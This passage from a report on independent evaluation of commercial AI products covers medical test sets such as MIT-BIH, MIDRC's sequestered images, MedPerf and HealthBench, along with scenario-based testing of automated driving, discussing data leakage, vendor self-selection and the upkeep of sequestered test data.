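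Naming the products also lets readers compare each one with its earlier results. EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in a multicentre trial that preceded its FDA clearance, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. In London its sensitivity was 98.2%, but its specificity was about 60%. The main English analysis counted any sign of retinopathy as a flag, even if the patient didn't need referral, so much of the fall in specificity may come from this stricter setting.

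### Chest X-rays

Project AIR, a Dutch initiative to compare radiology products on sale in Europe, published its first results in *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection and Bone Age Prediction* (van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). The X-rays came from seven Dutch hospitals. The organisers invited 17 vendors, and eight of them submitted nine products, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*. Project AIR named every product in its results. Seven products detect lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. Four of these had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93, better than the human readers' average of 0.81, according to HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays*. The other three did not beat the readers.

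The organisers tested the products between June 2022 and January 2023 and published the results a year later. By September 2024 they were asking vendors for updated versions (Besouw, 2024, *Lung nodule detection on X-ray*). A published result may therefore describe software that hospitals can no longer buy. The follow-up test could solve that problem, but if it uses the same X-rays, vendors will have had a chance to learn from their earlier scores.

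A British study in May 2026 found even larger differences. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial products on X-rays from 5,235 patients whom family doctors had referred to one centre in Sheffield. Sensitivity for visible lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*. The percentages imply about 72 visible cancers, of which the weakest product found 15 and the strongest 56, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Radiologists had found about 43 in their original reports. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* (2026) reports that every product raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

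### Three reasons for a gap

A product may do worse in an independent test because the vendor chose favourable cases, because patients and equipment differ between sites, or because of drift. A curator could separate these causes by running one version of the software on four sets of cases, all labelled by the same rules. The sensitivities below are invented.

| Test cases | Sensitivity | What explains the fall |
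|---|---|---|
| Vendor's selection from clinic A, 2023 | 94% | |
| All patients at clinic A, 2023 | 90% | Favourable selection: 4 points |
| All patients at hospital B, 2023 | 83% | Difference between sites: 7 points |
| All patients at hospital B, 2026 | 80% | Drift: 3 points |

None of the studies described here did all of this, so their gaps can't be divided in the same way. The labelling rules have to stay fixed because changing a definition can produce a large gap by itself, as seems to have happened with Epic's first model.

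A better curator could remove favourable selection almost entirely by taking consecutive patients, including those with blurred photographs, as the London and Sheffield studies did. If the vendor says its product can't handle certain patients, the curator should report how many there were and how the score changes if they count as failures.

An AI product's accuracy can differ between sites no matter who curates the test data. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes two lung nodule detectors built on adult scans. One found 95.5% of nodules in adults and 53.1% in children, while the other found 83.9% in adults and 68.4% in children. The children's nodules were about half as wide on average. Because the two products ranked in the opposite order for children, an average over both groups would mislead a children's hospital. A curator should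 therefore collect cases from many kinds of site and publish a separate result for each.

A test at one hospital may not tell another how to set up sepsis software. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in their test, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get many more alerts if it used Michigan's. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

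*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 61% of surveyed hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data. Hospitals reported this themselves, and some of the checks may have been minimal. A small hospital may also have too few cases for a useful check. If a model's true sensitivity is 60%, a test on 50 sepsis patients could easily give a figure anywhere between 46% and 74%. Such a hospital would do better to have an outside curator pool its cases with those of similar hospitals.

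A curator can't prevent drift either, but it can measure drift by adding new cases and rerunning the same software. Live alerts also complicate testing because they may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify suspected infections. The model would then have helped make its own prediction come true. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

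### Companies that decline

All three of the comparisons that published an invitation count lost about half or more of the companies they approached.

| Comparison | Invited | Took part | Products named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US veterans, Lee and colleagues | 23 companies | 5 companies, 7 algorithms | No |
| English eye screening, Rudnicka and colleagues | 25 companies | 8 companies, 8 products | Yes |
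| Project AIR | 17 companies | 8 companies, 9 products | Yes |

The missing products are probably worse on average than the ones in the results. Some companies said they withdrew from the English study because they were not confident that their software would perform well on its images, according to its *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025). Others could not deliver the software in time or did not produce the right kind of output. Suppose a market has ten products with a sensitivity of 95% and ten with 80%. If five of the better products and one of the weaker ones enter a test, the average result is 92.5%, compared with 87.5% for the whole market. Companies that stay out of the test can keep quoting their own figures.

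In the theory of secret stress tests, a bank that expects to fail gives up the risky asset. A vendor can avoid a voluntary comparison without any such loss, since hospitals can still buy its product. Buyers therefore learn something from voluntary tests about the products that enter, but little about the rest of the market.

Lee and colleagues hid the companies' identities to encourage them to take part, but only 22% did, compared with 32% in the English study, which named its companies. This is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help much, because companies in the English study also had 15 months to submit and a national screening programme as a possible customer. Cleland and colleagues, several of whom worked on the English study, want researchers to admit only companies that agree to have their results published under their names, and to list every company invited.

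Buyers could put more pressure on vendors. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that radiology departments may one day refuse to buy products that have not been through an open comparison, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection*. A hospital can also test software it already uses, as Michigan did, without waiting for the vendor to volunteer it.

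### From accuracy to benefit

A correct prediction helps a patient only if someone sees it in time and changes the patient's care for the better as a result. Epic's first model flagged 843 of the 2,552 Michigan patients with sepsis, but only 183 of those 843 had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors were already treating the infection in most of the others.

False alarms also create work and expense that an accuracy score leaves out, so even the most sensitive product could do a hospital's patients more harm than good. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff using the second version would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. In the Sheffield study, if every false alarm had led to a CT scan, the extra scans would have cost between £1,200 and £244,000, depending on the product.

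The most direct way to measure benefit is a trial in which some patients or wards get the software and others don't, and researchers compare deaths, complications or readmissions. Such trials are rare. Lunde (2026), in *PLOS Digital Health*, reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed trials that didn't name the device, and a death rate is the wrong measure for software that only sharpens an image.

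FDA clearance "does not necessarily require demonstration of improved clinical outcomes", according to a medical summit report quoted in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of about 1,000 cleared devices, in which most of the recalled products from publicly traded companies had not been tested clinically.

Trials are scarce partly because they are expensive. If 10% of sepsis patients die and a good alert would reduce that to 9%, a simple trial needs about 27,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four health systems in the 2026 study had 7,401 sepsis patients in total. Accuracy tests are much cheaper and can come first, because a hospital doesn't need a trial to reject a product that finds 15 of 72 cancers.

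## Test sets in medicine

A hospital can test a product on its own records, as Michigan did. But a buyer comparing several products, or a regulator who must keep assessing new ones, needs a test set that somebody maintains for everyone. Medicine has had such sets since about 1980, and researchers still use the oldest. The main arrangements differ in who pays, who gets access and whether anyone adds new cases.

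| Arrangement | Curator | Who pays | Who gets access | Renewal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH heart recordings | Hospital and university laboratories | US government, for hosting | Anyone, free | No new patients since 1980 | Developers train on the test cases |
| American Heart Association recordings | Charity, then a non-profit custodian | US government, originally | Anyone who orders a copy | None since 1985 | The secret half is no longer secret |
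| Genome in a Bottle | Government laboratory | US government | Anyone | Corrected and extended answers | Very few people's DNA |
| Laboratory proficiency testing | Approved non-profit and state programmes | The laboratories | Enrolled laboratories | New samples, usually three times a year | Staff may take special care with test samples |
| MIDRC (medical images) | Three professional societies and a university | US government | Developers with a finished product, on request | New patients in batches | Open and secret cases come from the same hospitals |
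| MedPerf | Industry consortium, with hospitals | Members, hospitals and grants | Developers accepted by a test's organisers | Up to each hospital | Outsiders can't inspect the cases |
| HealthBench | Vendor | The vendor | Anyone | When the vendor chooses | The vendor's own model marks the answers |

### Heart recordings from the 1970s

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and monitoring software uses it to detect arrhythmias, or abnormal rhythms. In 1980 laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital began distributing the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, the first generally available test material for such software. The database contains 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, made between 1975 and 1979, according to its page on PhysioNet, the research archive that now hosts it. The laboratories picked 23 recordings at random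 from a collection of 4,000 and chose the other 25 to include rare but important arrhythmias. At least two cardiologists independently labelled each recording and then settled their disagreements, producing about 110,000 labelled beats.

The American Heart Association (AHA), a charity, sponsored a second database with federal money. Its creators made 80 recordings available to developers and withheld another 75 as a test set, so that nobody could tune software to them. They completed the database in 1985, and PhysioNet's *AHA Database Sample Excluded Record* (2003) says it has not been revised since.

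Both databases became part of the rules for testing heart monitors. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), whose members include device makers and hospitals, publishes EC57, a standard for testing arrhythmia software and reporting the results. PhysioNet lists five collections of recordings that EC57 and a related standard require, including the MIT-BIH recordings and 80 from the AHA. Developers could already obtain 80 of the AHA recordings, so the standards seem never to have used the 75 secret ones, the half that could have caught overfitting.

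The secrecy ended in about 2003, when ECRI, the patient-safety non-profit that is the recordings' exclusive custodian, put both halves on one DVD. ECRI Institute's *American Heart Association ECG Database DVD* suggests developing software on the first series and checking the final version on the second, but a developer who looked at the second series early would be hard to catch.

EC57 also doesn't specify how to divide the recordings between training and testing, as *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) points out. This gap has caused more trouble than peeking. Many researchers pooled all the beats and divided them at random. An average MIT-BIH recording has about 2,300 beats, so if 80% go into training, the software trains on about 1,800 beats from each person and is tested on the rest, which means it can score well by recognising the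 person.

*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares two ways of dividing heartbeat data into training and test sets, using the same older model for both. When beats from one patient could appear in both sets, the model found 90.0% of supraventricular ectopic beats, which are early beats that start in the upper part of the heart. When no patient appeared in both sets, it found 9.7%. For fusion beats, in which a normal and an abnormal beat merge, the figure fell from 87.5% to 0.5%.

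A way to divide the recordings by patient has existed for about two decades. It leaves out four recordings from people with pacemakers and puts 22 in each half. However, Silva and colleagues reviewed 122 studies, mostly highly cited ones from 2017 to 2024, and found that only a minority kept training and test patients separate and took proper account of other practical limits. Readers of the rest can't tell whether a detector works well or has memorised the heartbeats of the 47 patients.

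Even the careful studies have little test data. If a detector works well for 90% of people, the share measured among 22 test patients has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Estimates for rare beats are even less reliable, because nearly all of the fusion beats in the test half come from one patient. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because most beats are normal. They make up about 89% of the test beats in the counts given by *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026), which used this division in September. Software that called every beat normal would therefore be about 89% accurate without detecting a single abnormal beat.

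The September paper also shows that researchers can still follow a standard loosely after 40 years. It classes two kinds of escape beat, which the heart produces when its usual pacemaker is late, as supraventricular, while Silva and colleagues' table of the AAMI classes lists both as normal. Two studies could therefore use the same patients, divide them in the same way, and still score models on different tasks.

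Public access has let more than 500 sites use the MIT-BIH recordings, and anyone can repeat a published result. The recordings are still a useful minimum check, since a monitor that fails on them probably has a serious fault. Passing is much weaker evidence of how a monitor will perform on new patients, particularly if it is a modern single-lead patch. PhysioNet warns that most of the required recordings came from Holter monitors, portable recorders that patients wear for a day or so, and may favour devices designed for Holter recordings. The AHA cardiologists' labels also don't distinguish supraventricular ectopic beats from normal ones.

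### Genome in a Bottle

A curator can also update the answers while keeping the same cases. NIST, which runs the face recognition tests, does this for DNA sequencing through a project called Genome in a Bottle. It supplies vials of DNA from a few well-studied people. A laboratory sequences the DNA, runs its software and compares the genetic variants it finds with NIST's published list.

NIST released the first sample in 2015 and has issued several versions of the answers. Early versions left out stretches of the genome that the sequencing methods of the time couldn't read reliably. For one widely used sample, an update raised coverage of the reference genome from 85% to 92%. When researchers rescored one set of results against the updated answers, they found eight times as many missed variants. The software's output was the same, but the old version had left out many of the places where it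 made mistakes.

A panel of radiologists could easily make a test too simple by dropping every scan on which its members disagree. A later panel with biopsy results may also find many errors that the first panel couldn't see. A medical curator should therefore keep the difficult cases and relabel them when better evidence arrives. It should also put a version number on every score, or buyers will compare results based on different answer lists.

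NIST's answers are public, so developers can train on them. In 2020 an FDA challenge partly avoided this by letting entrants study the answers for a son's genome while the organisers held back new answers for his parents' genomes. The genomes still overlapped, since a son gets half his DNA from each parent. This was better than an open test, and it took little extra work because NIST was already preparing the parents' answers.

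### Unknown samples for laboratories

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require US medical laboratories that do anything beyond the simplest tests to enrol in a proficiency testing programme, which tests the laboratories themselves. State agencies or non-profit bodies, such as the College of American Pathologists, run these programmes with government approval. For most tests, the programme sends the laboratory five samples three times a year, and the laboratory pays to take part.

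Staff must handle the samples as they would a patient's, and they may not discuss the results with other laboratories before the deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends a sample to another laboratory for analysis can lose its certificate for a year or more. Without that penalty, cheating would be easy, because the laboratory has the samples and would only need to pay a courier to get a second opinion.

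Five samples are too few to rank laboratories. A laboratory usually needs to get at least four right to pass. One that gets 90% of samples right on average will pass 92% of the time, but one that averages 70% will still pass 53% of the time. Repeating the test helps, because the weaker laboratory will probably fail a round before long.

A programme could test sepsis models by sending each hospital 50 artificial patient records three times a year and checking which ones trigger an alert. The hospital would have to run them through its live system without warning staff that they were tests, which would need care because a doctor might try to find the patient. Nobody routinely tests hospital AI this way, but it would have one big advantage over the comparisons of retinal and chest X-ray software, because it would test the system as each hospital has set it up. A sepsis model may be sound when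 it leaves the vendor and then perform badly because a hospital has set the wrong threshold or connected the wrong laboratory feed.

The reference standard would be harder to establish. Proficiency programmes often use the answer that most laboratories, or a group of expert laboratories, agree on. If hundreds of hospitals run the same vendor's software, their agreement reflects the shared software and is not evidence that the answer is correct.

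### Copies of public image sets

Medical imaging has plenty of public data, much of it from universities and the US government, but it is hard to keep track of. In *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, Kinahan lists problems with earlier imaging AI, starting with "Frankenstein data sets" assembled from several unknown sources. Their labels can be wrong, and the same image can appear in both training and test data.

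Copying can put the same images in both the training and test data without anyone intending it. Suppose a university publishes 10,000 chest X-rays, and a hobbyist uploads 3,000 of them to a competition site in a different file format. A developer then trains on the university's set and tests on the hobbyist's, believing that the two are independent. The hobbyist's copy may lack the records of which images came from which patient, and it won't include later corrections to the labels.

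During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained software to recognise the disease from X-rays. They used images of infected adults as the COVID-19 cases and images of young children, taken from a popular public set, as the healthy or pneumonia cases. Software could do very well on that task by telling adults from children, and it would also have scored well on a test set assembled in the same way.

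### MIDRC's sequestered patients

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is the closest thing the United States has to a public sequestered test set for medical images. It started in August 2020 in response to COVID-19. Three professional societies lead it: the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The University of Chicago hosts it, and the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), provides most of its funding.

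Hospitals de-identify patients' images and send them to MIDRC, which makes about 80% of the patients' data public and sequesters the rest. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how MIDRC divides each new batch.

1. MIDRC checks whether it already holds images of the patient. If it does, the new images join the old ones, so no patient ends up on both sides.
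2. It sorts the remaining patients into groups, or strata, that match on hospital, type of image, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity.
3. Within each stratum, it randomly assigns about 80% of the patients to the open collection and 20% to the sequestered one.

This is called stratified sampling. To test it, Baughan and colleagues divided a sample batch of 5,000 patients 2,000 times. Black patients made up 27.7% of the batch and an average of 27.6% of the sequestered part, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. By the usual formula, their share of a simple random draw of 1,000 patients would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

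Stratified sampling can't help with very small groups. The six characteristics used in the experiment have 9,072 possible combinations, nearly twice the number of patients, so many strata hold one person or nobody. A stratum of one can't be divided 80 to 20, so chance decides where that person goes. For the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients in the batch, about three of whom would be sequestered, stratified sampling did no better than a simple random draw. To find out how a vendor's product performs for such patients, the vendor would have to wait for many more batches, or the curator would have to recruit hospitals that treat them.

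Stratifying by hospital puts some of each hospital's patients in the open collection and some in the sequestered one. A product trained on the open images will then be tested on new patients from the same hospitals, but FDA generally wants test data from sites that played no part in development. A hospital habit, such as placing a ruler beside suspicious moles, would appear in both collections, and software that had learned to rely on it would score better on the test.

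MIDRC could avoid this by asking each vendor which open data it used and drawing the test from other hospitals. Baughan and colleagues say that MIDRC will alter the mix of patients in some tests to check whether software works on a different population, but changing the mix of ages or races is not the same as changing the hospital.

### Drawing a test on request

Developers never receive the sequestered images, and no test uses all of them. In the planned procedure Kinahan describes, a developer submits a finished algorithm for a specific clinical task and patient population. MIDRC advises on the test, draws suitable cases, runs the algorithm in an isolated computing environment and reports the result to the developer, who can pass it to the FDA. According to Baughan and colleagues, the report gives only summary performance, so a developer doesn't learn which cases its software got wrong.

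Because many tests draw on one pool, MIDRC needs to know how hard it is working its images. It can use the load factor, a measure borrowed from computer science, which is the average number of test subsets that each image has been in. If 20 vendors each take a test of 1,000 images from a pool of 10,000, the load factor is

20 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 2

With random draws, about 12% of the images would never have been used and about 4% would have been used five times or more. An average can hide much larger differences if the vendors all want images of the same rare condition. Suppose the pool has only 300 images of collapsed lungs and each of the 20 tests needs 150 of them. The load factor for those images is 10, and a vendor that returns for a second test will see about half of its earlier collapsed-lung images again.

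In one trial with a measure of COVID-19 severity, AUC varied little from one subset to another, even at load factors well above 1. This suggests that random noise is not a major concern, but it does not address adaptive overfitting, so MIDRC would also need to count how many scores each vendor has received.

MIDRC's design fits what the FDA has suggested for software that detects abnormalities in radiology images. The agency's guidance on reusing test data gives the example of a scheme that draws cases at random from a growing database, retires images from outdated equipment, limits how often any case is used and lets developers see only summary results.

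### One challenge and its labels

A curator can select images quickly but can use them only if somebody has labelled them for the task. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case, a 2023 contest in which entrants had to write software that scores the severity of COVID-19 on a chest X-ray from 0 to 24. The hospitals' records didn't contain such scores, so the organisers recruited 22 volunteer radiologists to score the X-rays.

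Each volunteer first scored ten practice X-rays, and the organisers accepted only those who mostly agreed with an experienced chest radiologist. One volunteer read each training image, and three read each validation and test image. For the validation and test sets, the organisers based the reference score on the median of the three readings. The exercise took roughly 5,900 readings. The organisers left out 256 images that three people had already read so that the data would still match the US population of COVID-19 patients.

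The radiologists often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between sets of readings was between 0.68 and 0.74. The winning algorithm's agreement with the reference scores was 0.885. This doesn't prove that the software was better than a radiologist, because each reference score was the median of three readings. A median varies less than a single reading, so comparing two radiologists involves more noise than comparing the software with the median.

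The contest's rules are worth copying. Entrants got feedback on a validation set of 197 images but were ranked on a separate set of 814. They could submit at most three algorithms for the final test and saw no scores until it was over. People who had helped organise the contest, labelled test images or seen the data early could not compete, nor could their direct reports. The winners had to publish their algorithms. More than 60 teams registered, according to MIDRC (2023), and nine submitted a final algorithm.

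These 814 images came from cases reserved for contests, not from the sequestered collection. MIDRC sequesters part of each batch for FDA purposes before it reserves other cases for contests, and it withholds the contest cases from the public only until the contest ends. The next contest therefore needs a new test set and more volunteers.

### MIDRC, FDA and money

MIDRC has geared its work to FDA from the start. Two FDA scientists co-wrote the paper on stratified sampling. In 2023, when it held more than 29,000 sequestered imaging studies, MIDRC planned a "mock FDA submission" with the contest's runner-up and offered the two best teams help with the real process. However, no FDA authorisation is publicly known to have relied on its sequestered images. One may exist, because FDA's public summaries often include little about where test cases came from, but MIDRC would have good reason to announce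 it.

Vendors may also see little to gain from a MIDRC test. They can already choose their own test sites and submit the results, and the test would add the risk of a bad score. Unless FDA asks for an independent test or gives a faster review to products that have passed one, most vendors will probably keep using their own data.

MIDRC is receiving imaging studies faster than it can process them. It had taken in 309,270 by September 2023 and 567,397 by February 2025, while the number released to the public rose only from 152,772 to 189,997. Kinahan lists the other 377,400 as pending. He puts the number of imaging procedures in the United States in 2023 at more than 607 million. The early patients were also a narrow group. In the sample batch of 5,000, about half had COVID-19 and only 27 had an MRI scan, so about five would have been available to test MRI software.

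MIDRC depends on fixed-term federal contracts. ProPublica's *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) for Rapid Response to COVID-19* records that the first was worth $9.5 million and that NIH awarded it without competition after the University of Chicago submitted an unsolicited proposal. OpenGrants' *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) Year 3* lists a later award of $15.04 million dated 20 August 2026, which may be the contract's end date. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), another federal agency, gave $12 million to extend the collection to cancer, according to UW Bioengineering's *Paul Kinahan and cross-organizational team awarded ARPA-H funding*.

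In 2026 both sources were running down or up for renewal. Smetherman told Congress in *ACR FY27 Congressional Testimony to House LHHS Subcommittee* that the ARPA-H project MIDRC was working on should finish that year. According to G2Xchange's *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026), NIH published a notice in May asking which organisations could support MIDRC's operations, with replies due by 15 June. The notice was market research and committed no money. NIH evidently wanted MIDRC to continue, but a vendor planning a product for 2029 couldn't have known from the notice who would be running the tests by then.

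Kinahan calls the testing process "a route for sustainability", presumably because developers would pay for it. Their fees would make MIDRC depend less on Congress and more on developers. Fixing the fee and not letting developers choose the curator, as in the Gujarat audits, would limit their influence.

### Sending the model to the hospitals

MIDRC asks hospitals to hand over copies of their images, and many won't. MedPerf, a platform from the consortium MLCommons, sends models to the hospitals instead. The organisers of a test define the task and the scoring, the developer packages its model to run on any suitable computer, and each hospital runs it on its own patients' data and shares only the scores.

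In a 2022 contest on brain tumours, organisers used this approach to run 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. The models did well on average but failed badly at some sites. A central collection of images from five hospitals would probably have missed several of those failures.

The drawback is that nobody outside a hospital can look at its cases. If a model scores 90% at 31 hospitals and 60% at the remaining one, the cause may be an unusual scanner, different patients or a radiologist who outlined tumours by different rules. The organisers can send every hospital the same labelling instructions and a few practice cases, much as MIDRC did with its volunteers, but they can't check the resulting labels. Each hospital also has to find staff time and can drop out whenever it likes, so renewing the test data depends on dozens of separate decisions.

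The American College of Radiology has a similar system called ACR Connect. Smetherman, who runs the college, says its network has more than 20,000 clinical sites and lets developers test algorithms there with little transfer of patient data. She said this while asking for research funding, and a site in the network may not be willing to label 500 scans for someone else's product. But even 1% of the sites would be 200, far more than any of the independent comparisons of commercial products has used.

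### Results the vendor announces

The AHA has returned to testing, this time with a company. Its new service runs vendors' heart software on patient records held by Dandelion Health, which assembles data from several US health systems. This division of work is sensible because the vendor doesn't choose the patients and the AHA has no product to protect. But in July 2026, a vendor announced the result of its own product's test.

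A favourable result from such a service may be sound, but readers need to know how many products were tested and how the others scored. The AHA could tell them by registering every test and publishing every score itself, though some vendors might then decline to take part.

Obermeyer (2025) told Congress in *Obermeyer Written Testimony* that FDA relies on long and opaque processes and should concentrate on how well a system predicts in new, representative data. He co-founded Dandelion, which would gain from that change, but his argument about new data is right and agrees with the evidence from Epic's first sepsis model. It does not settle who should hold the data. The Coalition for Health AI found that question difficult, and its plan for a network of testing laboratories drew complaints about conflicts of interest.

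OpenAI, a vendor, handles nearly every part of HealthBench, the test of medical conversations it published in 2025. The test has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 marking criteria, written by 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. One criterion might give points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, and another might take points away for recommending a drug that clashes with one the patient already takes. A language model marks each answer against the criteria.

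Few universities could have paid for as much of doctors' time as HealthBench required, and OpenAI released it for free. Its format is also closer to real use than a multiple-choice exam. But OpenAI chose the conversations, and the standard marker is one of its own models. That marker may give higher marks to answers written in the style of its own model family, which a tester could check by having a rival company's model mark the same answers. The conversations are also public, so later models may have trained on them, and a vendor can deliberately train its model to satisfy the criteria. HealthBench is useful to developers looking for weaknesses, but a hospital choosing between OpenAI's model and a competitor's should want a second test that neither company wrote.

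### The international plan

In 2018 two United Nations agencies, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), formed a focus group to benchmark health AI worldwide on secret data. More than 20 topic groups worked on subjects such as eye disease, tuberculosis and snakebite. Each group was to define its task, collect cases from several countries and keep them from developers.

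The focus group finished in 2023, and a new body, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, took over. The group had produced guidance and prototype software, but not an international service to which vendors routinely send their products.

The plan probably relied too heavily on volunteers. A topic group needed hospitals willing to release data under different privacy laws, doctors to label it and somebody to run the computers for years. No government required vendors to take the test, so there was no steady income to fund the work. US proficiency testing is much more routine and has lasted for decades, largely because laboratories have to enrol to stay in business.

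### Public money for training data

Governments are still spending on medical data for AI, but mostly to help people build systems. For example, the US Department of Health and Human Services commissioned reports, dated July 2026, on how to govern a public repository. These reports concern training data, so they don't settle who should hold the test cases.

NIH has gone a little further in a new programme called PRIMED-AI, which combines images with other health data to build tools that help doctors make decisions. The American College of Radiology (2026) reported in July that NIH will fund a separate centre to validate these tools. This keeps developers from evaluating their own work. The centre's stated role doesn't include checking the hundreds of commercial products that hospitals already use.

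The American College of Radiology is also helping the National Cancer Institute build a public repository of scans and clinical data from 15,000 people screened for lung cancer, at up to 15 sites. Smetherman says researchers will use it both to develop algorithms and to validate them, and she doesn't mention a sequestered share. The institute should decide on one before it releases the data, since it can't make a released scan secret again. It should also set aside whole hospitals instead of a fifth of the patients at each. Three of the 15 sites would provide about 3,000 people. If 1% of them have lung cancer, that is 30 cancers, and the estimated detection rate of a product that finds 90% of cancers would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. That would be precise enough to identify a very poor product, but ranking the good ones would require data from several more years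 of patients.

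## Test sets in transport

Curators test automated driving on scenarios, or described traffic situations, because the vehicles in a recording can't react to the car under test. The alternative is to let the cars drive and count the crashes. In an interview for *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023), Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick said it would take more than 11 billion miles to prove that automated cars are safer than human drivers, if the improvement is 20%. A fleet covering a million miles a day would need 30 years, and its software would change many times in that period. Most of those miles would be uneventful, whereas scenario tests concentrate on the few seconds in which a car might crash.

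### From a recording to a test run

TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, runs a scenario database called StreetWise. Its method, described in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024), would handle a car cutting in as follows.

1. A car with sensors records the position and speed of everything around it.
2. Software tags the moments when another vehicle changes lane and extracts those in which it moves in front of the recording car.
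3. The software reduces each event to a few numbers, called parameters, such as the two speeds and the gap between the vehicles.
4. From many such events, the curator estimates how often each combination of values occurs.
5. The curator draws combinations from these statistics, including some that nobody has recorded, and turns each into a test run.
6. The tested car drives the run, usually in a simulator, and the tester measures its response.

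A scenario can be a general description ("a car cuts in"), a range ("it is 10 to 60 km/h slower and 2 to 40 metres ahead") or a single run ("30 km/h slower, 10 metres ahead"). Curators publish some of these levels of detail and keep others secret.

The tester also has to decide which crashes count as failures, since no car can avoid every one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a limit for cut-ins. Let v be the speed at which the automated car is closing on the other vehicle. The time to collision is the gap divided by v, and the automated car must avoid a crash if this time is above

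v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here β is the car's maximum braking, 6 m/s², ρ is the delay before it starts to brake, 0.1 seconds, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force, 0.3 seconds. Suppose the automated car is doing 50 km/h when a van cuts in at 20 km/h. The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, so the limit is 8.3/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, which is a gap of 7.9 metres. The car must therefore avoid hitting the van if it enters 10 metres ahead, but a crash would not automatically be a failure if the van enters 6 metres ahead.

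Hard braking would throw standing passengers over, so for a shuttle that carries them, the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² and requires the shuttle to avoid fewer crashes.

| Closing speed | Smallest gap at which most cars must avoid a crash | The same for a shuttle with standing passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.3 m | 2.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 7.9 m | 15.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 27.3 m | 60.5 m |

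Real cut-ins also differ in weather, lighting, road curvature and how sharply the other driver steers. Six parameters with ten values each give a million possible runs, so testers have to sample. If a car would crash in 1% of the combinations, testers have a 37% chance of missing the fault with 100 random runs and a 5% chance with 300. Doing 300 runs is easy in a simulator but not on a test track.

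The curator's statistics matter as much as the test runs. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate a car's overall risk. For each scenario, the tester multiplies how often it occurs by the chance of a crash and the likely harm, then adds up the results. Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, the car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins, and 1% of those crashes kill someone. The risk is one death in 100 million hours, a tenth of the EU regulation's indicative level for acceptable overall risk. If the cut-in really happens once in 1,000 hours, the same car with the same test results reaches that level from this scenario alone.

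### Britain's proposal for a regulators' database

The Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Automated Vehicles (MUSICC) was a British project to build a scenario library that different testers could share. In June 2019 the UK presented it to WP.29, the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Companies were building databases for their own products, so the UK proposed a separate one for regulators, which UNECE would store and member governments would oversee. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for CAVs (MUSICC)* (2019), France supported the idea and Japan said the forum already shared that idea, but Germany warned that a database would be hard to set up.

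In *AV Certification*, Balcombe (2020) expected that vendors would have to simulate every relevant scenario in a database, and asked whether that database should be international. The French government's transport directorate, DGITM (2022), described a plan for the forum's working group on validation to set up a catalogue.

By November 2023 the plan had stalled. A representative of the International Telecommunication Union told the forum that the working group had no time to create a catalogue and that it would be difficult to maintain. Even the UK was still considering whether UNECE needed its own database, and the UK representative asked who would be responsible for maintaining one.

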